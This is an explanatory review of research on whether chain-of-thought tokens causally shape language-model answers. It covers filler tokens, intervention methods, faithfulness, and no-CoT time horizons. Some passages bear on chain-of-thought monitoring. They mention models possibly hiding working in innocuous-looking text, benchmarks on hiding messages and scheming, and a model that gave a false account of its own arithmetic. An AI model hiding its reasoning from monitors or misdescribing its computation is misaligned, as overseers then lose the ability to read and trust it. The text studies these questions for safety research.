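# The causal role of chain-of-thought tokens in language models

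## What would it mean for a reasoning token to matter?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Suppose a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. If it must answer at once, it may give 27, but if it first writes "23 - 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", it gives 9. This example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports that putting eight worked solutions into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, more than doubled its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought without worked solutions in the prompt.

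The model writes its reasoning before its answer, but that order does not show that the text caused the better answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the model may settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. Knowing how a model gets from one word to the next helps show what the text could contribute.

### How a written token feeds the next one

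A token is the unit of text a language model works on, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path of a token through one. The model turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts, attention and a small network that works on one position at a time. Each part reads the vector and adds its result to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for each possible next token. One run through the whole stack is called a forward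 pass, and it yields one next token.

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. At each layer, every position produces a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. A later position compares its query with the earlier keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. Software stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that the next pass doesn't have to recompute them. The cache is not a second memory, since the model could rebuild all of it from the tokens, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) note in *State over Tokens*.

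In this arrangement information travels forward along the text and upward through the layers, never down. A position at layer 40 can draw on what earlier positions held when they reached layer 40, but not on what they worked out at layer 60. Writing a token gets around this limit. After each pass, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next pass takes it in at the bottom layer. In the cafeteria problem the model may need much of its depth to arrive at 3. Once "3" is in the text, the next pass can use all the layers for 3 + 6. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, stress that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Levy and colleagues therefore treat reasoning tokens as stored state, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner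 and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, bound the longest computation a network can do without them.

A reasoning token leaves two things for later computation. One is the word itself, which enters the first layer of the next forward pass. The other is a set of keys and values at each layer, which later positions can attend to regardless of what the word was.

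### Three ways to a better answer

The most obvious explanation is that the words help because of their meaning. If the text contains "3 apples left", the model can add 6 to 3 without working out the 3 again. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, call this the semantic-trace hypothesis. They contrast it with the forward-pass-computation hypothesis, under which the extra positions help because each one gives the model another column to compute in. The computation might then work just as well if the token were a dot.

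The text could also act as a cue. A passage in the style of a careful textbook makes a careful answer more likely to follow, and worked examples show the model what format to use. Lanham and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the style of the reasoning may lead the model to imitate a more thoughtful writer.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by testing three variants. In the first, the model wrote only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem. In the second, it gave the answer before the reasoning, so the prompt could still elicit relevant knowledge but the model could not use the reasoning to reach its answer. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning at all. In the third, the model wrote just the equation, which helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K. For the models of 2022, the evidence favored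 the explanation that the content of the reasoning matters, and that on harder problems it helps to express that content in words.

### Subtracting one accuracy from another

Later experiments mostly compare three conditions, which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, set side by side. In the CoT condition the model writes its reasoning. In the no-CoT condition it must answer at once. In the filler condition, fixed text with no information about the problem, such as dots or counting, stands between question and answer. With A for accuracy:

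- A(CoT) − A(none) is the whole effect of the reasoning.
- A(filler) − A(none) is the effect of the extra positions and of any cue the filler gives.
- A(CoT) − A(filler) is the remainder, which researchers usually credit to content.

The whole effect is the sum of the filler effect and the remainder. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems with no reasoning, 45% with dots and 80% with reasoning. The whole effect is then 40 percentage points. The filler effect, which comes from the positions and the cue, accounts for 5 of them, and the remainder is 35. An uplift is a gain over the no-CoT condition, measured in percentage points.

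The effect of a whole reasoning chain on accuracy varies widely. On one set of GSM8K problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports 97.0% accuracy with a reasoning chain and 6.0% from the question alone. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but lowered it from 71% to 66% on HellaSwag, a text-completion task.

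Splitting the whole effect between extra positions and content is harder than measuring it, because the split depends on the filler. If the filler is too short, the model gets fewer positions than the reasoning gave it, and the effect of the missing positions is wrongly attributed to content. Wei and colleagues used dots that matched the length of an equation, which is shorter than a full written solution. Lanham and colleagues avoided the problem by trying many filler lengths, up to that of the longest chain of thought they had sampled for the question.

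Filler can also make a model abandon its answer format. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on several models. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, got about 90% of four-digit multiplications right without filler. When the filler was a list of animals or colors, its accuracy dropped to nearly zero, and it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Subtracting that near-zero score from A(CoT) would make the reasoning appear to add about 90 percentage points to accuracy, even though much of the difference comes from formatting.

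A milder version of the same problem is that filler is unlike anything in the model's training data. Lanham and colleagues suspect this caused small performance drops on two of their tasks. Sensible replacement text has this problem too. Wang and Reid reworded 335 reasoning traces to make them wordier, then checked whether the model would have produced the first token of each new version itself. It would not have in any of the 335 cases.

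Filler tokens can improve performance without doing any computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The filler still improved performance on multiplication without worked examples. Those positions could not have computed anything about the question, so the gain must have had another source, perhaps the way filler shifts positions and redistributes attention.

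The cue is the hardest part to isolate, because the dots in the filler condition lack the tone of real reasoning. Any benefit the model gets from that tone is therefore counted in the remainder, along with the benefit of the content. A large remainder is good evidence that something about the reasoning text beyond its length matters, but weaker evidence that the stated facts and steps matter.

### Direct and total effect

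The contrasts treat the reasoning as one block, but a single sentence or token within it can affect the answer either directly or through what the model writes next.

Take six boxes of twelve eggs, nine of which break. The model writes two sentences, "Six boxes of twelve make 72 eggs. Nine broke, so 63 are left," and answers 63. An experimenter now changes 72 to 82. If the second sentence stays as it was, the model will most likely still answer 63, because 63 is there to copy. If the experimenter deletes the second sentence and lets the model write on, it will probably write that 73 are left and answer 73. The direct effect of the first sentence is its influence with all the other text held fixed, and here it is close to zero. The total effect includes its influence on later text, and here it is large. Write s₁ for the original first sentence, s₁′ for the altered one, s₂ for the original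 second sentence and P for the probability that the model answers 63:

- direct effect = P(63 | s₁, s₂) − P(63 | s₁′, s₂)
- total effect = P(63 | s₁) − P(63 | s₁′), where the model writes its own second sentence each time

Lanham and colleagues give a real example of the total effect. In a percentage problem whose correct answer was 7.2%, they changed a 24% in the reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the mistake, got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

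Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure both effects in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. To measure the total effect, they remove a sentence, resample the rest of the text from that point 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from runs that keep the sentence. The model often writes the same thought again, which reveals little about the thought's importance, so they count only the runs where the replacement differs in meaning. To measure the direct effect, they leave the text unchanged, block all attention to one sentence, and record how the probabilities of later tokens change. The two measures agree loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 across 20 reasoning traces. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, but some is expected because the two methods measure different quantities.

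Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate direct effects with less compute. They delete one step, keep everything else, and measure the change in the log-probability of each later step. This requires only forward passes over existing text. The result holds only for the trace tested and does not show what the model would have written without the step.

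### Needed, used and truthful

People who say that a model's reasoning "matters" may mean that the model needs the text, that it uses the text, or that the text truthfully describes the computation. The model needs the text if it does worse without it. It uses the text if changing what the text says changes the answer. The text is truthful if a reader who takes it at face value learns how the model got its answer. Any of these can hold without the others.

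A model can use its reasoning while hardly needing it, as happened on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the model that Lanham and colleagues tested from 42% to only 43%. Yet when they cut the reasoning short or planted a mistake in it, the answers changed more than on any of their other seven tasks except AQuA. On easy grade-school science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning, and tampering with the reasoning rarely changed the answer.

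A model can need tokens without using their content, as experiments with filler show. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, small systems of equations to solve without written reasoning. It solved 31% without filler and 61% with filler between the question and the answer. The model therefore needed the extra tokens for many of these problems, but the kind of filler made little difference, since dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally across the paper's tasks. A row of dots also doesn't describe any computation, truthfully or otherwise.

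Levy and colleagues construct an example of text that a process needs and uses but that misleads a reader. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each from the ones before. Their program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads, so its page shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program uses every entry to compute the next, but a reader who takes the entries for Catalan numbers is wrong about all of them. Something similar happens in language models when a prompt contains a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) splits the hint's total effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that runs through the reasoning. It finds that the reasoning shifts the answer even when it never mentions the hint, so the model is using text that leaves out a cause of its answer.

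An account of a model's reasoning can be true even if the model neither needed nor used it to reach the answer. This is easiest to see when the account comes after the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with features that calculate. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it falsely described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. If it had described the lookup instead, the account would have been true, but it still could not have affected the answer, which the model had already given.

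The usual word in this literature is "faithful", but authors define it differently. Barez and colleagues require that each step be relevant to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, that the text leave out no critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. By that standard, reasoning that the model does not use cannot be faithful. Lanham and colleagues hold that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed may still be faithful, though there is then no strong reason to expect it. The two positions conflict less if separate terms are used for whether the model uses the reasoning and whether the reasoning is truthful.

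For a single step, even "needed" is too coarse. A model may reach 63 and then write a check that reaches 63 again. Remove either sentence and the answer stands, though each would have been enough. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore compute two numbers. Let P be the probability of the model's original answer if it must answer right after step s. Let C be the steps before s, and let s′ and C′ be copies with slightly altered numbers:

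- necessity = P(C, s) − P(C, s′)
- sufficiency = P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)

Their score for a step is the average of the absolute values of its necessity and sufficiency scores. A redundant check can score near zero on necessity and high on sufficiency, so a test that only alters one step in otherwise intact reasoning would miss it.

The table lists the main interventions on reasoning text. They help show whether a model needs the text and whether it uses it. To judge whether the text is truthful, researchers must also have evidence of what the network computed.

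| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Makes the model answer with no reasoning text | Does the model need the text? |
| Fill | Puts dots or counting in place of the reasoning | Do extra positions, or the cue they give, help without content? |
| Cut short | Stops the reasoning at some step and forces an answer | What would the model answer at this point? |
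| Alter | Changes a number or plants a mistake | Does the answer follow what the text says? (Direct effect if later text stays fixed, total effect if the model writes on) |
| Resample | Removes a sentence and lets the model write on many times | What is the sentence's total effect? |
| Take gradients | Computes how the answer's probability responds to small changes in each token's input vector | Which tokens is the answer directly sensitive to, with the text held fixed? |

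## How well do models answer when they may not write any reasoning?

Researchers measure every uplift from the no-CoT score, so an error in that score distorts the uplift. If the model writes some reasoning before its answer, the no-CoT score is too high and written reasoning looks less useful than it is. If an unfamiliar format makes the model perform worse, as some kinds of filler did with Qwen3.5-397B, the score is too low.

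### Keeping a model from writing

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses a fairly typical setup in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). The prompt tells the model to answer immediately with a number and nothing else. Ten example problems, each with a bare answer, come first as earlier turns of the conversation. Greenblatt then writes the first word of the model's reply, "Answer:", and the model continues from there. This step, called prefilling, leaves the model little room to start explaining.

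Many commercial interfaces do not allow prefilling. For models behind these interfaces, Greenblatt instead ends the user's message with "Answer:", which is a weaker constraint because the model still generates the start of its reply. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) combines prompts written for each benchmark with structured output, a setting that allows only replies in a fixed format.

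Experimenters can also make an open-weight reasoning model skip its thinking block, where it writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. If they insert both markers with nothing between them, the model starts writing where the answer belongs. It could still work through the problem in the answer itself, so the instruction to be brief remains necessary.

Commercial reasoning models may reason in text that the provider hides from users, so an answer that looks immediate may follow hundreds of hidden tokens. Experimenters can check for this with the count of reasoning tokens that the provider reports with each reply. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes such a check on an OpenAI model. The experimenters set the reasoning effort to low and told the model that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and must give the answer as its very first token. The reported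 count was zero for all of the roughly 71,000 replies in one part of the experiment. This check depends on the provider's count being accurate, but without it, a no-CoT result from a reasoning model is weak evidence of what the model can do without written reasoning.

Even when a model is fully prevented from writing any reasoning, it still does a lot of computation. It processes every token of the question through all its layers, and an answer of several tokens takes several forward passes. But it can't write down an intermediate result and build on it.

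### Remembered answers

A model that has memorized an answer can give it without reasoning, so a leaked benchmark inflates the no-CoT score. Greenblatt encountered this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 80 to 90% of problems from three standard competition sources (the MATH dataset and past papers of two American high-school contests, the AMC and the AIME) with no reasoning.

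The high score alone did not prove memorization, but the solve rate was also unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which is stronger evidence. A model that works out its answers should fail more often on harder problems, because they take more steps or a less obvious idea. If the model retrieves the answers from memory, a hard problem takes no more work than an easy one.

So Greenblatt assembled a set of 907 problems that were easier or more obscure. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests. Another 40 or so come from a contest held after the model's training data ended. On each source, the solve rates of Opus 4.5 and its predecessor Opus 4 fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the set without reasoning and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens first, so reasoning added about 46 percentage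 points.

Two problems from the set illustrate its difficulty. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff the eight tentacles of an octopus in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. The other asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11, and the answer is 8. Opus 4.5 estimated that a strong high-school student would need three to four minutes for either. When the prompt repeated the question five times, the model solved the octopus problem but not the palindrome one.

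The contamination check is limited because Opus 4.5 supplied both the difficulty ratings and the answers. Greenblatt's best guess is that most of the problems appear in the training data, though usually without the answer beside them. The check could also miss a milder form of memorization. If websites copy easy problems more often, a model might remember those problems more often, which would produce the expected downward slope without any reasoning.

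Random arithmetic avoids this difficulty. Greenblatt generated 3,000 expressions with five to seven operations on integers between −99 and 99, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2,034 (// means division rounded down). It is very unlikely that any model has seen this expression before. Opus 4.5 got nearly half of such problems right without writing any reasoning. The table gives Greenblatt's results for several models with no filler or repeats in the prompt.

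| Model | Competition math, no-CoT | Random arithmetic, no-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.1 barely improves on GPT-4o in either column, although it is much stronger when it can reason in writing.

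### Turning accuracy into minutes

Accuracy depends on the choice of problems, so a score of 45% on one set is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. For a measure that depends less on the problem set, researchers use a method from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They estimate the 50% no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a problem takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of solving it without writing any reasoning.

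The fit needs two numbers for each problem: the time t that a human takes, and whether the model solved it. A logistic curve in the logarithm of t then describes the chance of success, and it can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and k sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. One of the fits for GPT-6 Astra has h = 18.7 minutes and k = 0.554, which gives an 80% chance of success at t = 1.5 minutes and 22% at three hours. Success falls gradually, so the model fails some problems much shorter than its horizon and solves some that are much longer. These times are how long a human takes to solve the problem, and the model answers at once whatever its horizon.

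Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on easy math problems, and found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every nine months. The weakness is that no humans were timed. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a median AIME participant would take on each problem. Greenblatt considers these estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer to correct them with real human baselines.

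How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If Opus 4.5 guessed twice the true time for every problem, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If it overestimated hard problems by a larger factor than easy ones, the doubling time would also be wrong, because newer models would seem to improve faster than they did. Greenblatt gives no horizon for GPT-3.5 or the two weakest Claude models tested, because the set has too few problems under half a minute and Opus 4.5 is unreliable in its time estimates for them.

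### Beyond mathematics

*Think Fast* (Ward et al., June 2026), which Greenblatt co-authored, addresses both weaknesses, the narrow subject and the absence of humans. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The tasks cover math, coding, factual knowledge and software tool use, along with safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text and reasoning about scheming. Some tasks require a single-token answer, while others require longer text or several turns of action.

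Ward and colleagues took human times from existing data where a benchmark had them and ran small trials to measure them for others. The people in these trials had a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. For the remaining benchmarks, a newer Claude model, Opus 4.7, estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. The trend stayed roughly the same when they kept only the questions with measured human times, which resolves much of the worry about Greenblatt's earlier estimate.

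GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Greenblatt's estimate of nine months is well inside that interval, so the two estimates do not conflict. Leaving out any single model or adding the longer tasks changed the doubling time little, and the doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

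The horizon of a single model is much less certain than the round figure of three minutes suggests. For GPT-5.5, the interval runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes. It comes from recomputing the horizon 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs. A different choice of benchmarks can therefore change the result a lot. On some tasks GPT-5.5 answers questions that take humans far longer than three minutes, and on others it fails questions that take them seconds.

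A second measure replaces human time, t in the formula, with the length in tokens of a model's written reasoning. The small OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the measure uses the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. On this scale GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, meaning that without writing any reasoning it solves half of the questions for which o3-mini needs that many tokens. The token horizon has doubled every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571.

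That interval is narrower than the one for human minutes, but partly because the calculation treats the token counts as exact. The team also dropped every question that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts, so the token measure doesn't cover questions beyond that model's ability. This did little harm for the models in the study, which rarely solved such questions without reasoning. Stronger models may solve them more often, and the measure would then lack the questions that best distinguish those models.

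Any such trend could reflect memorization, because newer models were trained on more text and may have memorized more answers. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall of facts, and they consider the horizon a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. They respond that many of the questions require reasoning, and they keep the datasets off the public internet so that future models do not train on them. This is weaker evidence against memorization than Greenblatt's check, since a model may have memorized the answer to a question that would otherwise require reasoning. Better evidence is that models have also improved on tasks with little to memorize, such as random arithmetic.

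METR had earlier measured a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models may reason in writing, about half the no-CoT figure. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. The small difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in Greenblatt's table is consistent with this explanation.

The team presents its horizons as a lower bound on unwritten reasoning. Reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, and a better prompt might improve their results. A model could also hide some of its working in innocuous-looking text, which the test would not detect. The test does not measure whether models reason silently when they are free to write, and some write out steps they do not need.

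### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

Extrapolating their trend, Ward and colleagues expected horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the 2028 forecast within months. In September 2026, researchers tested it on about 29,000 questions from 37 of the benchmarks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* makes clear how rough that range is. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and the model scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The team then added ten invented benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail every question, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an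 hour. When the team instead left out the benchmarks on which performance did not vary, the estimate was 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this excludes the benchmarks on which the model does best.

One reader objected that the invented failures contradict the fitted curve, which predicts that the model would succeed fairly often on long tasks. The reply was that the curve is hardly informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that GPT-6 Astra still fails many puzzles that take humans far less time. It solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen grids, a related number puzzle. It seems unlikely that a model that fails these would solve a two-day problem without written reasoning. But the estimate depends on how many failures one invents. With three invented benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, instead of ten, it rises to 43 minutes.

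Accuracy on shared questions is firmer evidence of the jump because it doesn't depend on a curve. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition math, apparently a version of Greenblatt's set, and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The gains were much smaller on other tasks, such as crosswords. Part of the rise may come from the new "immediate-recall" prompt, which helped elicit answers without reasoning and was not used with GPT-5.5. The team doubts that this harms the comparison.

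The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured a similar jump and published its results in December 2026 in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The models AISI had tested before reached at most about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

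Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings, which would have taken almost three years at the pace Ward and colleagues measured. The size of the jump is debatable, but separate teams found it, and their numbers on math roughly agree. AISI had earlier estimated 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, and the September rerun gives a median of 24 minutes for the competition problems alone, with an interval from 17 to 41. The minutes are not quite comparable, however, because AISI's refer to strong competition students, who work faster than the average person. A problem rated at 40 minutes on AISI's scale could take most people longer.

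### Perplexity and architecture

Why the no-CoT score rises at all is a question about training. Most of it starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. The usual measure of success is perplexity. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that really comes i-th, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet turned into an assistant.

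Wang, Low, Che and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity. One would expect this, because the base model cannot write out any reasoning during pretraining. If a text gives a problem and then its solution on the next line, the model has to assign a probability to the solution straight away, and it can lower its perplexity by working out more of the problem inside the network.

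The OpenAI team links what they call CoT controllability, a model's ability to control what its written reasoning contains, to reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results, and to training on text written by other models. They name two different factors, perplexity and architecture, for better no-CoT reasoning. This division makes sense for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning lets them write before they answer and so rewards them for making good use of that writing. It would also explain how a model's score with written reasoning can improve greatly while its no-CoT score hardly changes.

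In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and no-CoT performance. draganover argues that improvements in perplexity consistently bring better no-CoT performance in the finished models, and asks every leading AI company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Asking for separate figures from each company is sensible because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so values from different companies cannot be compared directly.

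The correlation does not show that lower perplexity causes the improvement. Successive base models tend to be larger and to have more training data, and either change could improve both numbers. Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, and draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends the residual stream through the same layers several times before producing a token. Results from late layers can then return to early layers without passing through written text, so the model can take more steps in a row before writing anything. If the reports are right, much of GPT-6 Astra's jump may come from this extra depth, which a forecast based on ordinary transformers could not have accounted for.

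## Does meaningless text in place of the reasoning help?

In experiments on models from 2022 and 2023, filler gave almost no gain over the no-CoT condition. Several newer models do gain from filler, usually by a few percentage points and occasionally by more than ten.

### Early results, 2022 and 2023

Wei and colleagues ran the first filler test, the dots control. The table gives the accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on four of their tasks.

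| Task | No reasoning | Dots | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 6.5% | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| MAWPS (simpler word problems) | 43.2% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Joining the last letters of the words in a name | 5.8% | 7.2% | 77.5% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0% | 50.7% | 99.6% |

The letter and coin tasks are better evidence than GSM8K. Reasoning added only 7.8 points on GSM8K, so if dots had produced a tenth of that gain, it would have been hard to tell from noise. On the letter task, reasoning added almost 72 points, but dots added only 1.4.

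Lanham and colleagues ran a more thorough version in 2023 on eight multiple-choice tasks. They replaced the model's reasoning with strings of "...", lengthening them five tokens at a time. Accuracy did not increase, and they concluded that models do not use the extra computation for helpful but unstated reasoning. However, most of the tasks left little room for an effect, since full written reasoning added 15 points on AQuA but at most 4.4 on any of the other seven.

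In a replication at Redwood Research, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, the model had to write the filler itself. In one prompt, it had to count to 10 before giving the greatest common divisor of two numbers. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did not benefit, and they often got the filler wrong, such as by skipping a number when counting to 20. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K but showed no clear benefit on three other math tasks, and it was not obvious why GSM8K was different.

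These failures may occur because models rarely see such text in training and so never learn to use it. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested whether training could change that. They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary of a one-billion-parameter model. During pretraining, they inserted pauses at random places, making up a tenth of each sequence, and did not train the model to predict them. During fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, they placed 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. A comparison model went through both stages without pauses.

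The model that had pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the comparison model on eight of nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and 8 points higher on CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues introduced pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Adding 10 or 50 periods to the comparison model's input did not help. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model toward quick computation. These results suggest that a model has to learn to use extra positions, and that starting in fine-tuning is too late for the full benefit.

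### Counting to 300

Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) that many newer models benefit from filler without special training. The experiments used the same competition problems, random arithmetic and immediate-answer prompt as the no-CoT tests above.

In the filler condition, the prompt also says that filler tokens will follow the problem "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". The filler is a line of numbers counting from 1 up to a chosen number. Greenblatt also tested problem repeats, which replace the counting with copies of the question, labelled "Problem (repeat 2)" and so on.

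Counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%, and stating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. The type of filler hardly mattered for this model. Accuracy was 50% with a row of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a dummy Latin text. The next table shows how the effect depends on the length of the count.

| Filler counts up to | Competition math | Random arithmetic |
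|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | not tested |

Most of the gain comes from the first 30 numbers. On arithmetic, the benefit peaks at 100 and then shrinks, though counting to 1,000 still scores almost nine points higher than no filler. The gain from repeating the problem also levels off, but it shrinks less at high counts. Opus 4.5 scored 59.9% with 40 copies of an arithmetic problem, the same as with five.

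The gain of 5.8 points on 907 problems is very unlikely to be luck. Greenblatt gave the model the same problems with and without filler and used a paired t-test, which is based on the change on each problem. The model mostly solves the same problems in both conditions, so much of the random variation cancels out, and the p-value is about 4 in 10 million. If the two scores had come from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.3 points, and chance would have produced a gap this large about once in 80 tries.

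The size of the effect varied widely between models. This table gives the change in percentage points for nine of them, measured with the amounts of filler and repeats that had seemed best for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Competition math, count to 300 | Competition math, 5 copies | Arithmetic, count to 100 | Arithmetic, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
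| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

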